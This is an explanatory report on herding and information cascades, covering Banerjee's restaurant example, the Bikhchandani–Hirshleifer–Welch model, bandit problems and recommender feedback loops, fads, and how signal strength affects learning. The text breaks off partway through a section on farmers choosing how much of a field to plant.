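# Herding and information cascades: the sequential-choice model and what it implies for automated recommendation

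## What herding means, and how a recommender system can take part in it

Herding, in economics, is the tendency of people who choose one after another to copy the choices of those before them. Economists study it because copying can be sensible for each person and still leave the group with the worse option, even when its members together know enough to avoid it. Recommender systems rank or select songs, products, news or videos for a user, usually from records of past choices and ratings. They raise the same concern because they use what earlier users did to shape what later users see, then treat the later choices as new data.

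### Two restaurants

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with two neighboring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time, all knowing that A is slightly more likely to be the better restaurant, by 51 percent to 49. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of imperfect information that nobody else can see about which restaurant is better, such as a friend's remark or a half-remembered review. All the signals are equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 point to B. The person whose signal points to A happens to arrive first.

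That person goes to A. The second person infers from this that the first had a signal for A, and weighs it against her own signal for B. The two signals cancel, leaving her with the original 51 to 49 odds in favor of A, so she goes to A as well. She would also have gone to A if her signal had favored it. The third person knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. He goes to A, and the other 97 follow. All hundred eat at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

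The theory dates from 1992, when Banerjee's paper and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, appeared within months of each other. The two papers independently showed that fully rational people can end up ignoring their private information.

### The arithmetic of copying

The reasoning of the second customer follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

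odds on A after the evidence = odds on A before × (chance of the evidence if A is better ÷ chance of the evidence if B is better)

Let p be the accuracy of a private signal, meaning the probability that it points to the better option. A signal for A multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), and a signal for B divides them by the same number. Banerjee's story gives no figure for p, so this example assumes 0.7, which makes the multiplier 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The odds on A start at 51/49, or about 1.04. The first customer's choice reveals a signal for A, which raises the odds to 2.43, a probability of 71 percent. The second customer's signal for B lowers the odds back to 1.04, a probability of 51 percent, so she chooses A.

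The 71 percent is the social belief, the probability that A is better as judged by an outside observer who sees only the earlier choices. It stays at 71 percent through the hundredth customer because none of the choices after the first depended on a signal. A hundred choices therefore give the observer only as much evidence as one. An observer who could see all hundred signals would put the odds that B is better at roughly 10^36 to one.

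Suppose instead that the second customer had followed her own signal. Her chance of the better meal would have been 49 percent instead of 51. The third customer would have learned that she had a signal for B, added his own, and put B at 69 percent. He would have gone to B, and so would everyone behind him. She has no reason to weigh the benefit to these later customers, since they are strangers to her. Economists call this kind of effect, in which one person's choice changes what later people can learn, an information externality.

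### Herds and cascades

Information cascades and herds are different, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. In an information cascade, a person's best choice is the same whatever their private signal. In a herd, everyone from some point on makes the same choice, whether or not private signals still matter. In the restaurant story, the cascade begins with the second customer, and the herd includes all hundred.

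Herds and cascades can each occur without the other. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that a cascade need not produce a herd when popularity lowers the value of an option. If A fills up and the wait reaches two hours, the next arrival may go to B without consulting any signal. A herd can form without a cascade only if some people could hold strong signals. For example, a few potential customers may have worked in A's kitchen and would walk away if they knew it was dirty. The line at A may continue indefinitely because none of them turns up, or because the kitchen is clean. Each further customer who chooses A is then slight evidence in its favour, since someone with bad news would have left, so people keep learning slowly, whereas in a cascade learning stops.

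An observer who sees only the list of choices cannot tell these two situations apart, because the list is A, A, A in both. To separate them, a researcher has to know what the choosers privately knew, which is a strong reason to run experiments in which the researcher hands out the signals. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Banerjee's "herd behavior" means essentially what others call a cascade, and economists also use "herding" for several unrelated things.

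### Other reasons people act alike

Most uniform behaviour can be explained without a cascade. Refusals of donated kidneys show how hard it can be to separate the causes. *The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2009) describes how administrators in the United States sort compatible patients into a queue for each kidney from a deceased donor, then offer it down the queue until someone accepts. A patient who receives an offer therefore knows that everyone ahead has refused. Those refusals are evidence that the kidney is poor, and they may lead the patient to refuse it even when their own doctor thinks well of it.

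A long run of refusals can also have other causes. Every doctor may have noticed the same flaw. The kidney deteriorates on ice as the offers go round, and patients near the front can be choosy because they expect better offers soon. Zhang accounted for these possibilities in a statistical model and still found that patients inferred poor quality from earlier refusals. However, De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2021), in *Herding with Heterogeneous Ability*, found that herding in British transplantation was common but wasted few good organs.

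The kidney queue excludes some causes of similar choices that operate almost everywhere else. Patients don't have time to talk to each other, privacy gives them little opportunity to do so, and nobody gains status by having the same kidney as a neighbour. In ordinary markets, people often choose alike because they share a taste. Many also benefit directly from using what others use, such as a telephone network or a video format, which economists call a positive payoff externality. Social pressure leads people to conform, either because those who deviate are punished or because people like fitting in. Banerjee also contrasts his account with a reputation-based one by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which managers imitate one another to persuade an employer that they are able.

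These mechanisms respond differently to new information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch argued in 1992 that conformity based on punishment, direct benefits or a taste for conformity becomes harder to change the longer it lasts. A cascade, by contrast, stays fragile. If a passer-by outside restaurant A announced one more signal for B, no more reliable than any customer's own, the social belief would fall back from 71 percent to 51. The next customer with a signal for B would then go to B, however many people were already eating at A. Users of a messaging service, however, may all learn that a rival is better and still stay, because their friends are on the old one.

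Real cases usually have several causes, as Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 survey. A song may climb a chart because it is good, because people want to discuss it with friends, and because listeners take its position as a sign of quality. Only the last of these involves learning from others' choices, which is the subject of the rest of this report. The fact that many people chose the same option is therefore weak evidence by itself that they learned from one another, and much of the empirical work is an attempt to rule out the other explanations.

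### What a recommender system does

In the restaurant story nobody organises the flow of information. Each person sees the whole line and both doors. On an online platform, software decides which items and which traces of earlier choices a person sees, and it does so in a cycle:

1. It collects records of what users clicked, bought, played or rated.
2. From those records it estimates how likely a particular user is to want each item.
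3. It ranks the items by that estimate.
4. It shows the user the few at the top.
5. The user picks one, or leaves, and the result joins the records for the next round.

Recommendations shape choices, and those choices become the data for later recommendations. This cycle is called a feedback loop, and it can occur even when the system makes no personal predictions. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version familiar from review sites, in which a customer reads the ratings, chooses a product and leaves feedback, which the platform adds to the totals that future customers see.

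The loop leaves a gap in the data because a platform learns how people respond to an item only when it shows them that item. Play counts alone don't show whether a song with ten thousand plays is appealing or spent a month at the top of the page, or whether a song with ten plays is dull or was rarely offered.

### Exploration, exploitation and the bandit problem

Computer scientists and statisticians study this gap through the multi-armed bandit problem, the problem of choosing repeatedly between options of unknown value. It is named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm has a fixed set of options, called arms, and a number of rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random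 from that arm's fixed distribution. It gets no information about the arms it did not pick. Similarly, a news site that shows each visitor one headline can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but cannot record whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different one. An investor who buys one stock a day has an easier task, because the day's prices also show how the other stocks did.

In each round, the algorithm can therefore explore, by trying an uncertain option to learn about it, or exploit, by taking the option that looks best now. Researchers evaluate a strategy by its regret, which is the expected total reward from always choosing the best arm minus the expected total reward from the arms the strategy picked. Every strategy incurs some regret while it learns, but a good strategy's regret grows more and more slowly as the rounds accumulate.

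A strategy that only exploits follows the greedy rule of always choosing or recommending the option with the best record so far. This rule can settle permanently on the worse option. Suppose 60 percent of listeners would finish song X and 50 percent would finish song Y, and the platform plays each song once, to one listener. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or one in five, the first listener abandons X and the other finishes Y. X then has an average of zero and Y an average of 100 percent, so the greedy rule plays Y to everyone who follows. Y's average drifts down towards 50 percent but can never fall to zero, because one person did finish it, while X's average stays at zero because nobody hears it again. As long as the rule stays in force, the platform loses about 10,000 finished plays for every 100,000 listeners, compared with playing X.

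The greedy rule can fail even when a platform starts with more than one trial per song, although the better song would then rarely score nothing. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and their colleagues proved that the rule can abandon the better of two options with substantial probability after starting with many samples of each. Their result also covers people who follow the rule themselves, such as customers who buy the product with the best average rating.

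Greedy choice is sometimes harmless. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives a simple case in which two options give fixed rewards, each user gets two tries, and only the better result counts. The first user tries both, and from then on everyone knows which is better. Variety among users can also help, because people with different needs try different options and so provide the exploration that greedy choice lacks. The proofs that greedy choice works well because of this variety rely on strong assumptions about how varied the users are and how rewards depend on their characteristics.

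The greedy failure resembles an information cascade but has a different cause. In the restaurant line, customers cannot see one another's signals. If all hundred posted theirs on the door, the crowd would move to B. Song X has no hidden supporters whose opinions the platform could publish. Its full record is accurate and visible to everyone, but it is too short to reveal that X is better, so somebody has to listen to X again.

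When signals are hidden, it helps to pass on the reasons behind choices. Zhang's simulations suggest that kidney patients would decide better if they knew why others had refused. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (2024) reports that lung offers already come with the reasons for any earlier refusals. When nobody is trying the alternative, the operator has to arrange for some people to try it, and they may get a worse result than they otherwise would have.

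### Whether the loop locks people in

A recommender system can have both problems. It records that a user clicked but seldom why, so it learns little of the user's private information. It also controls which options users get to try. It is an empirical question whether a system that learns from choices it has influenced locks people in, as the customers in Banerjee's line lock one another in.

The effect may be stronger on a platform than among diners choosing a restaurant, because a diner outside A can see that B exists, while a listener may never come across a song that the software has stopped playing. But it could instead be weaker, because ratings record some bad experiences, whereas the line outside A shows only who went in. Users also differ in taste, many of them search on their own, and an operator can deliberately show items with little history. To establish lock-in, a study has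 to show that an early lead arising from luck or placement persists, and that people would prefer an alternative to the leading option if they met both on equal terms.

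## The basic model of an information cascade

In Banerjee's restaurant example, the second customer ignored her signal because everyone started with a slight leaning towards A. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that people also end up copying one another when nothing favours either option at the start, and economists still use their two-option model to explain cascades. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, so one can calculate exactly how often a crowd settles on the worse option and how easily new information can change its choice.

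### The rules

People choose between A and B one at a time, in a fixed order. One option is better, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the better one. Each person gets 1 for choosing the better option and 0 for choosing the other, regardless of what others choose.

Before choosing, each person receives a private signal that points to the better option with probability p, where p is more than one half. Errors in the signals are independent of each other. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly and knows that everyone else does too. A person who finds A and B equally likely to be better tosses a fair coin.

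In the 1992 paper, people decide whether to adopt or reject a practice, which is the same problem with different labels. The examples here still use restaurants, with p = 0.7 unless otherwise stated.

### The first four customers

The first customer has only her own signal, so she follows it. Her choice reveals the signal to everybody behind her.

Suppose she went to A. If the second customer's signal also favours A, he puts the probability that A is better at 84 percent and goes there. If his signal favours B, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. He therefore goes to B only if his signal favours B and the coin also sends him there, so anyone who sees A followed by B can be sure that his signal favoured B. A followed by A is less conclusive, because he may have had a signal for B and gone to A on the coin toss.

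If the third customer sees A and then B, the signals behind those choices cancel, and she has only her own signal to go on, as the first customer did. If both went to A, she has to allow for the possibility that the second chose by tossing a coin. When A is better, the chance of seeing two choices of A is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 0.595. When B is better, it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 0.195. The odds on A are therefore about 3.05, a social belief of 75 percent. If her own signal favours B, the probability that A is better falls to 57 percent, and she still goes to A. She would choose A whatever her signal, so she is in a cascade. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the model, gives the general result: for a person who sees two choices of A and has a signal for B, the probability that A is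 better is (p + 1)/3. This is above one half whenever p is above one half, so two matching opening choices always start a cascade.

If the choices so far are A, A, A, the fourth customer learns nothing from the third and also chooses A. If they are A, B, A, the first two choices cancel out and the third reveals a signal for A, so the fourth customer is in the same position as the second. He chooses A if his own signal favors it and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If he ends up at A, the fifth customer is in a cascade.

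Only one thing about the earlier choices matters, which is how far one option leads the other. When the options are level, people follow their own signals. When one leads by one choice, people whose signals favor it choose it, and the rest toss a coin. When one leads by two, everyone chooses it. A score of 52 to 50 therefore has the same effect as 2 to 0, and customers need only a tally on the door, not the full list of choices. Ohio State University's notes compare this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until somebody leads by two points.

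### How often the crowd is right

When the two customers in a pair choose different restaurants, the next customer is in the same position as the first, so we can consider the customers two at a time. Suppose A is the better restaurant.

| What the pair does | Probability | With p = 0.7 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | p(1 + p)/2 | 0.595 | Everyone goes to A |
| Both choose B | (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 | 0.195 | Everyone goes to B |
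| One chooses each | p(1 − p) | 0.21 | The next pair starts afresh |

The first two people make different choices only if their signals differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the second person's coin flip then goes against the first person's choice, which has probability 1/2. The probability that they choose differently is therefore p(1 − p).

Let q be the probability that the crowd ends up at A. It can get there through the first pair, or through a later pair after a split, in which case the chance is q again:

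q = p(1 + p)/2 + p(1 − p) × q

Solving for q gives

q = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

At p = 0.7 this is 0.595/0.79, or 0.753. About three cascades in four are right and one in four is wrong.

Cascades usually start early. If each person's private signal is correct with probability p = 0.7, on average about two and a half people choose before a cascade starts, and the chance that none has started after ten people is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 2,500. Weaker signals delay cascades only slightly, and even when p is just above one half, the chance that none has started after ten people is under 1 in 1,000.

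A customer who couldn't see the others' choices would be right 70 percent of the time, so watching the line adds about five points, however long it is. If customers could see each other's signals, the majority of the first 25 signals would be right 98 percent of the time, and later customers would come even closer to certainty. When signals are less accurate, watching choices gives people a smaller share of this possible improvement.

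| Signal accuracy | Accuracy in the long run | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56.6% | 4% |
| 60% | 63.2% | 8% |
| 70% | 75.3% | 18% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 29% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 40% |

Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate in their survey that the share in the last column never reaches one half, however good the signals are.

These figures assume that undecided people flip a coin. In a revised version of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that undecided people follow their own signals. The first two choices then reveal the first two people's signals, and the probability of a correct cascade becomes p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 84.5 percent at p = 0.7. Cascades still start, after about three and a half people on average, and nearly one in six is wrong.

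Slight overconfidence can make the group more accurate. Suppose that only the second customer slightly overrates his own signal, and that the others know it. He never tosses a coin, so his choice always reveals his signal, and the line's long-run accuracy rises from 75 to 81 percent.

The order of the signals matters as well as their number. If the first four signals are A, A, B, B, everyone goes to A, but the same signals in the order B, B, A, A send everyone to B. If the order is A, B, A, B, the outcome depends on the coin. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that chance differences in the order of early signals can determine where everyone ends up.

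The 1992 paper gives tonsillectomy as a possible real case. Surgeons performed the operation on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times as much, and the only explanation anyone found was a difference in medical opinion. Separate cascades in each region would produce that pattern, but so would surgeons in the same region having trained under the same teachers, and we can't tell which happened from the rates alone.

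### Why a long line is easy to turn

The log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of A against B, makes it easier to see how little the crowd knows. It is zero when A and B are equally likely, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is, and it turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. A signal of accuracy 0.7 multiplies or divides the odds by 0.7/0.3, so it adds or subtracts ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

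After the first customer chooses A, the social belief is 0.85. If the second also chooses A, that adds only 0.27, because she may have chosen by coin toss, and the total becomes 1.12. A third customer with a signal for B subtracts 0.85, which leaves 0.27. This is still above zero, so she chooses A. A cascade begins once the social belief exceeds the weight of a single private signal. From then on, choices add no information, so the total is still 1.12 after a thousand people. If the signals were public and A really were better, the total would grow by about 0.34 per person on average and reach about 340 after a thousand people.

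So the thousandth customer relies on evidence worth about one and a third signals. Suppose a food inspector then publishes a report in favour of B that is as accurate as one customer's signal. The social belief falls to 0.27. The next customer follows her own signal, choosing B if it favours B, because 0.27 − 0.85 is negative, and A otherwise. Even a report that is only 58 percent accurate would be enough to make choices depend on private signals again.

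The crowd may not move to B after the report, because the next customer may have a signal for A, which restarts the old cascade. If B is better, the crowd ends up choosing B 62 percent of the time. If A is better and the report was mistaken, the crowd still moves to B 11 percent of the time.

Over time, public signals make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the probability that the thousandth person would be in a correct cascade when signals have an accuracy of 0.75. It was 0.81 without any public information, 0.86 with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 0.98 with an average of ten.

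The paper gives two farming examples. Iowa farmers took an average of nine years to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and then adopted it widely. The paper suggests that this was probably because further evidence had arrived. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers using a hybrid seed rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, because the seed yielded three times as much as the old one. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 percent. This reversal was rapid, but it is poor evidence of a cascade. The villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse, which they could learn by eating it, whereas in the model nobody learns how an earlier choice turned out.

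A cascade's fragility also depends on people recognizing how little information the crowd's choices carry. Someone who counted each of a thousand diners as a separate signal would need hundreds of contrary reports to change his mind. Laboratory experiments can test whether people make that mistake, because the researcher knows everyone's signals.

### How better information can lead to worse choices

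Once a cascade has started, choices reveal nothing new, so everyone has reason to welcome a public signal. However, a public signal that arrives before the first choice can do harm.

Suppose an app recommends one of the two restaurants to everyone before the doors open, and its recommendation is right 71 percent of the time. Each customer's own signal is right 70 percent of the time. The recommendation has log-odds of 0.90 and a private signal 0.85, so the first customer follows the app whatever her signal. Her choice reveals nothing about her signal, so the second customer is in the same position, and the whole line follows the app. Long-run accuracy is 71 percent, compared with 75.3 percent without the app.

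The first two customers do better with the app, since each would have been right only 70 percent of the time without it. The third would have been right 74 percent of the time without the app and does worse with it, as does everyone after her. Among 10,000 customers, about 430 more go to the worse restaurant than would without the app, even though following it is the best choice for each customer.

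A slightly less accurate app would have done less damage. If its recommendation is right 69 percent of the time, a customer whose own signal contradicts it follows her signal, so later customers can infer that signal from her choice. The recommendation also breaks ties that customers would otherwise settle by tossing a coin. Long-run accuracy is then 80 percent, nine points higher than with an app that is right 71 percent of the time. Part of the gain from the weaker app comes from replacing the coin toss, however. If undecided customers followed their own signals instead, long-run accuracy would be 84.5 percent without an app, and either app would lower it.

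Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which a barely informative public signal does harm. Each person receives a private signal that is bad, middling or good, and adopting a practice costs slightly more than half of what it pays if it works. Without the public signal, the first person rejects the practice only on a bad signal, so the second person can tell a bad signal from the others. The public signal is right 51 percent of the time. If it is unfavourable, the first person also rejects on a middling signal, and the second can no longer tell bad from middling. The second person's expected gain falls from 0.0425 to 0.0311.

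For this reason, they doubt whether health authorities should rush to release sketchy findings, and they cite the early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol. A later study contradicted those reports and ended the oat bran fad, and another partly restored the original claim. This concern does not apply to strong evidence, such as that on smoking, because a sufficiently accurate announcement makes up for the private signals that people ignore after hearing it.

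### Fashion leaders and junior judges

A well-informed person at the head of the line, whom economists call a fashion leader, has the same effect as the app. If the first customer's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time, the second customer defers to her and everyone after him does the same, so accuracy stays at 71 percent. If her signal is right only 69 percent of the time, the second customer follows his own signal when the two disagree. Accuracy then reaches 80 percent down the line, and everyone from the third customer on does better than they would behind the more expert leader.

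Experts may well choose to go first. If people could wait to see what others did, but lost something by waiting, the best informed would have the least to gain from the delay. The 1992 paper concludes that anyone who wants a village to adopt better sanitation should persuade the early and respected adopters, since the others will copy them.

Some courts have judges vote from the most junior to the most senior. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that, according to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, did this, and United States Navy courts follow a similar practice. Suppose three judges have private judgments that are right 65, 70 and 75 percent of the time, and each votes for the verdict he thinks more likely to be right. If the most senior votes first, the other two defer, and the court is right 75 percent of the time. If the most junior votes first, the second judge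 follows his own view, the third decides the case whenever the first two disagree, and the court is right 78.5 percent of the time.

Having the junior judge vote first does not always help. If three judges have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent, the senior judge's opinion deserves more weight than the other two together. The court is right 80 percent of the time if he votes first, but 79 percent if the junior judge does, because the two weaker judges can then outvote him. A more general remedy is to collect early opinions independently. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient seeking a second medical opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor about the first opinion.

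### Fads

The model so far assumes that the better option stays the same. If it might change, a cascade can break even when no news arrives, because people are no longer sure that what the crowd knew is still true.

The example in the 1992 paper uses accurate signals, with p = 0.9. After a hundred people have chosen, there is a 0.1 probability that the better option is redrawn at random, as might happen if both restaurants changed chefs. The redraw picks the same option half the time, so the chance of a real change is 5 percent. Nobody can see whether a redraw has happened.

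After 100 people have chosen, a cascade is almost certainly under way. If it is on A, it is right with probability 94 percent. A 5 percent chance that the better option has since changed lowers the belief in A to 89.6 percent. A private signal is right 90 percent of the time, so the 101st person follows hers. If she and the next person both have signals for B, a new cascade starts on B. This happens with probability 9.35 percent, nearly twice the probability that the better option has changed. The total probability of a switch to B is higher, because the crowd can also reach B after a longer sequence of mixed signals.

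The paper calls such swings fads, but most of them move the crowd to the better option. About half of the 9.35 percent comes from cases in which A was the wrong choice all along and the moment of doubt let the crowd discover this. About two fifths comes from cases in which the better option had changed. Only the remaining tenth comes from misleading signals that moved the crowd away from the right option.

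The example also works by a narrow margin. One possible new draw breaks the cascade only if its probability exceeds p(1 − p), which is 9 percent at p = 0.9, just below the 10 percent the paper uses. At p = 0.7 the threshold is 21 percent, so a 10 percent chance of a new draw would not break the cascade. It would lower the belief in A from 75.3 to 72.8 percent, which is still too high for one opposing signal to overturn.

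Smaller doubts have the same effect if they keep coming. In *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, Huang (2022) studies a model in which the better option can switch before every choice, with a small fixed probability. Each choice in a cascade copies earlier ones and adds no information, while the evidence behind them becomes outdated. Eventually the social belief is less informative than a private signal, and people go back to using their own signals. If the better option switches 1 percent of the time and signals are right 80 percent of the time, no cascade can last more than 19 choices. The better option then changes about once in 100 choices, and behaviour changes on average at least once in 44. Huang proved that, in the long run, behaviour changes more often than the better option if the probability of a switch is below p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a signal is right.

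Huang also examined what happens when people can see all the earlier signals. In the 1992 example, this would lower the probability of a change in behaviour to about 5 percent, the same as the probability of a real change. Huang found that when signals are right 60 percent of the time and the better option switches 1 percent of the time, people who see all the signals change their behaviour about 50 percent more often than people who see only choices, because they never stop reacting to new signals. But when signals are very accurate and switches are frequent relative to errors, people who see the signals change their behaviour less often. Therefore, if people change their behaviour more often than the better option switches, it doesn't necessarily mean that private information has been wasted.

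A changing world also lowers the value of copying. Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022), in *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, point out that a society can respond to change only if its members regularly act on new information, which limits how much they can rely on one another. More accurate signals can lengthen the periods in which nobody responds.

### Banerjee's model: many options, one of them right

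The restaurant story comes from the introduction to Banerjee's paper, but in the paper's model the options are all the points on a line from 0 to 1. Exactly one point gives a reward, and choosing a point near it is no better than choosing one far away. At the start, every point is equally likely to be the rewarded one.

Each person receives a signal with probability s. The signal indicates a particular point, which is correct with probability r and otherwise random. Banerjee also needs rules for ties. A person with no signal and nobody to follow chooses 0, a point that everyone understands to mean "no information". A person indifferent between her own signal and someone else's choice follows her own signal. A person with no signal who could follow several people picks the highest-numbered of their choices.

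With infinitely many points, two wrong signals never indicate the same one, so two signals that match must both be right. Anyone whose signal matches an earlier choice can therefore be certain that the choice is right.

The first person follows her signal if she has one. The second follows his own signal if he has one and otherwise copies her. Suppose the third person has a signal but sees that the first two chose the same point, which is neither 0 nor the one her signal indicates. The first person must have had a signal, which was as likely to be right as the third person's. The second either had no signal and copied, or had the same signal as the first, which would prove the point correct. Because of that second possibility, the third person drops her signal and joins them. The fourth person does the same. Two people are again enough to start a herd, although one of them may have had no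 signal.

The herd is wrong forever if the first signal is wrong and so is every signal after it until somebody without a signal comes along and copies. The probability of this is

(1 − s)(1 − r) / (1 − s(1 − r))

If s and r are both one half, this equals one third. In one case out of three, nobody finds the right point, even in a population of millions where a quarter of the people have correct signals. In the other two, somebody finds it early and nearly everyone ends up there. If everyone chose alone, about a quarter would find it every time. Copying therefore gives the average person a much better chance than choosing alone, but it also creates a real risk that everyone fails together. That risk approaches certainty as the signals become less reliable.

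Herding in Banerjee's model depends on the all-or-nothing reward. If near misses paid nearly as much, people could adjust their choices slightly to reflect their signals, and later people could infer those signals from the choices. Banerjee found that a moderately larger prize for the first person to find the right point does not delay the start of the herd, but a much larger one does.

Hiding the early choices works better. Suppose the first 20 people choose without seeing one another, and then everyone else sees all 20 choices. If any two of them agree on a point other than 0, they must be right, so everyone else can safely follow them. With s and r at one half, the chance that at least two of the 20 find the right point is nearly 98 percent, compared with a two-thirds chance that the crowd finds it when everyone can watch from the start. The drawback is for the first 20, of whom only about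 five can expect to find it.

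## Which assumptions make the lock-in permanent

In the basic model, a cascade lasts forever unless news arrives from outside. This result depends on the strong assumptions that signals are free and take only two values, that people choose between two options whose prices never change, that everyone sees every earlier choice, and that everyone reasons perfectly. Changing one of these assumptions can end the lock-in, slow it down, or make it worse.

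### Bounded and unbounded signals

When every signal is 70 percent accurate, nobody in the line can be very sure on their own. In practice someone may know a great deal, like a customer who used to work in the kitchen. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how sure one signal can make a person, and unbounded if signals of any strength can occur, however rarely. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) proves that people who want the same thing are certain to learn the truth eventually if and only if signals are unbounded.

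To sketch the proof, let R be the log-odds on A from the earlier choices and r the log-odds from a person's own signal. She chooses A if R + r is positive. If signals are bounded, r lies between −M and M for some number M. Once R passes M, a cascade begins and R stops growing, as in the basic model, so the social belief never reaches certainty.

If signals are unbounded, the social belief cannot settle at 90 percent. Some people would still hold signals strong enough to make them go against the crowd, and there would be more of them if the crowd were wrong than if it were right. After enough people, an observer could tell which was the case by counting them, and the social belief would move away from 90 percent. The same argument rules out every level short of certainty. The belief must settle somewhere, because a person who applies Bayes' rule expects new evidence to leave their belief unchanged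 on average, and mathematicians have proved that beliefs of this kind always converge.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give two examples in which the signal is a number s between 0 and 1, and high numbers favour A. In the bounded example, the density of s is ½ + s if A is better and 3/2 − s if B is better. The strongest signal for A, s = 1, triples the odds on A, so no signal alone can make a person more than 75 percent sure. In the unbounded example, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s. Their ratio, s/(1 − s), has no upper limit, and a person with signal s assigns probability s to A being better.

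Suppose the customers keep choosing A. In the unbounded example, when the odds on A are x to 1, the next customer chooses A unless her signal is below t = 1/(1 + x). She chooses A with probability 1 − t² if A is better and (1 − t)² if B is better. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these probabilities gives x + 2, so starting from even odds, n choices of A raise the odds to 2n + 1 to 1. In the bounded example, the same calculation gives new odds of x(7 + 3x)/(1 + 5x), which stay below 3 however many customers choose A.

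| Matching choices in a row | Social belief, bounded example | Social belief, unbounded example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 95.5% |
| 100 | just under 75% | 99.5% |

The bounded example never produces a cascade in the strict sense, because a customer with a strong enough signal for B would always go to B. But such customers quickly become rare. If B is better, the probability that anyone will ever break a run of ten choices of A is about 1 percent. This is a limit cascade, in which choices settle and learning slows towards zero without ever stopping. In this example, one crowd in four ends up at the wrong restaurant.

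In the unbounded example, the eleventh customer would have a 9 percent chance of breaking the same wrong run, and the run is certain to end eventually. When somebody leaves a long run, the social belief in A drops immediately to about one third, because everyone can infer that she had strong private evidence against A.

### How long eventual learning takes

Learning eventually may be worth little. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, judge learning by its effect on people's expected welfare, which comes down to the expected number of wrong choices in an endless line. In the unbounded example, the number of wrong choices is always finite, but its average is infinite. If B is better, the probability that the first n customers all choose A is close to 1/(πn), or 3 percent for ten customers and 0.3 percent for a hundred. The expected length of this opening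 run of wrong choices is the sum of these probabilities over all n, which is infinite. The sum grows slowly, though, reaching only between four and five over the first million customers, so a crowd can do very well even when the average is infinite.

Rosenberg and Vieille found exactly when the average is finite. Let F(q) be the probability that a private signal leaves a chance of q or less that A is better. When the signals for A and B mirror each other, the expected number of wrong choices is finite if and only if

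∫₀¹ 1/F(q) dq < ∞

Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, give a simpler form of this condition for signals whose F(q) behaves like q^α when q is small. The condition holds only if α, which measures how rare very strong signals are, is below 1. The unbounded example has α = 1 and just fails. With α = ½, about one person in a hundred would need evidence with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and few real settings provide such strong evidence that often.

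Signals with a normal distribution (the bell curve) are also unbounded, but very strong ones are far rarer than in any of these cases. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) showed that the log-odds on the better option then grow only in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. Once the line is long enough, doubling the log-odds therefore requires raising the number of people to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. If the signals were public, the log-odds would grow steadily, as in the basic model.

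Solving their equation for normally distributed signals shows how much more slowly people learn from choices than from signals. Suppose a person choosing alone would be right 70 percent of the time. If the signals were public, eight or nine people would be enough, on average, to bring the social belief to 99 percent. When people see only choices, it takes about 5,000 people, even if all of them choose correctly. If a person choosing alone would be right only 55 percent of the time, about 150 public signals would be enough. When people see only choices, the social belief is still only about 75 percent after 10,000 correct choices in a row, and reaching 99 percent would take more than 10^70 people.

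Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also proved that learning from choices is slower than learning from signals, whatever the signals' distribution, although the speeds can be arbitrarily close. The expected time until the last mistake is infinite if signals are normally distributed, but finite if strong signals are common enough.

### More options to choose from

Someone who can only pick A or B reveals only which one she thinks is more likely to be right. If she can pick something in between, her choice reveals more about her belief. With a continuous range of choices, nobody falls into a cascade, provided that a choice close to the right one is almost as good as the right one. Banerjee's model does not meet this condition.

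Adding a few options may not prevent permanent lock-in. Suppose farmers decide what share of a field to plant with a new seed. The right share is the whole field if the new seed is better than the old one, and none of it if the new seed is worse. A farmer's loss is the square of the difference between his share and the right one. Each farmer's signal is correct 70 percent of the time, and a farmer who is indifferent follows his own signal.

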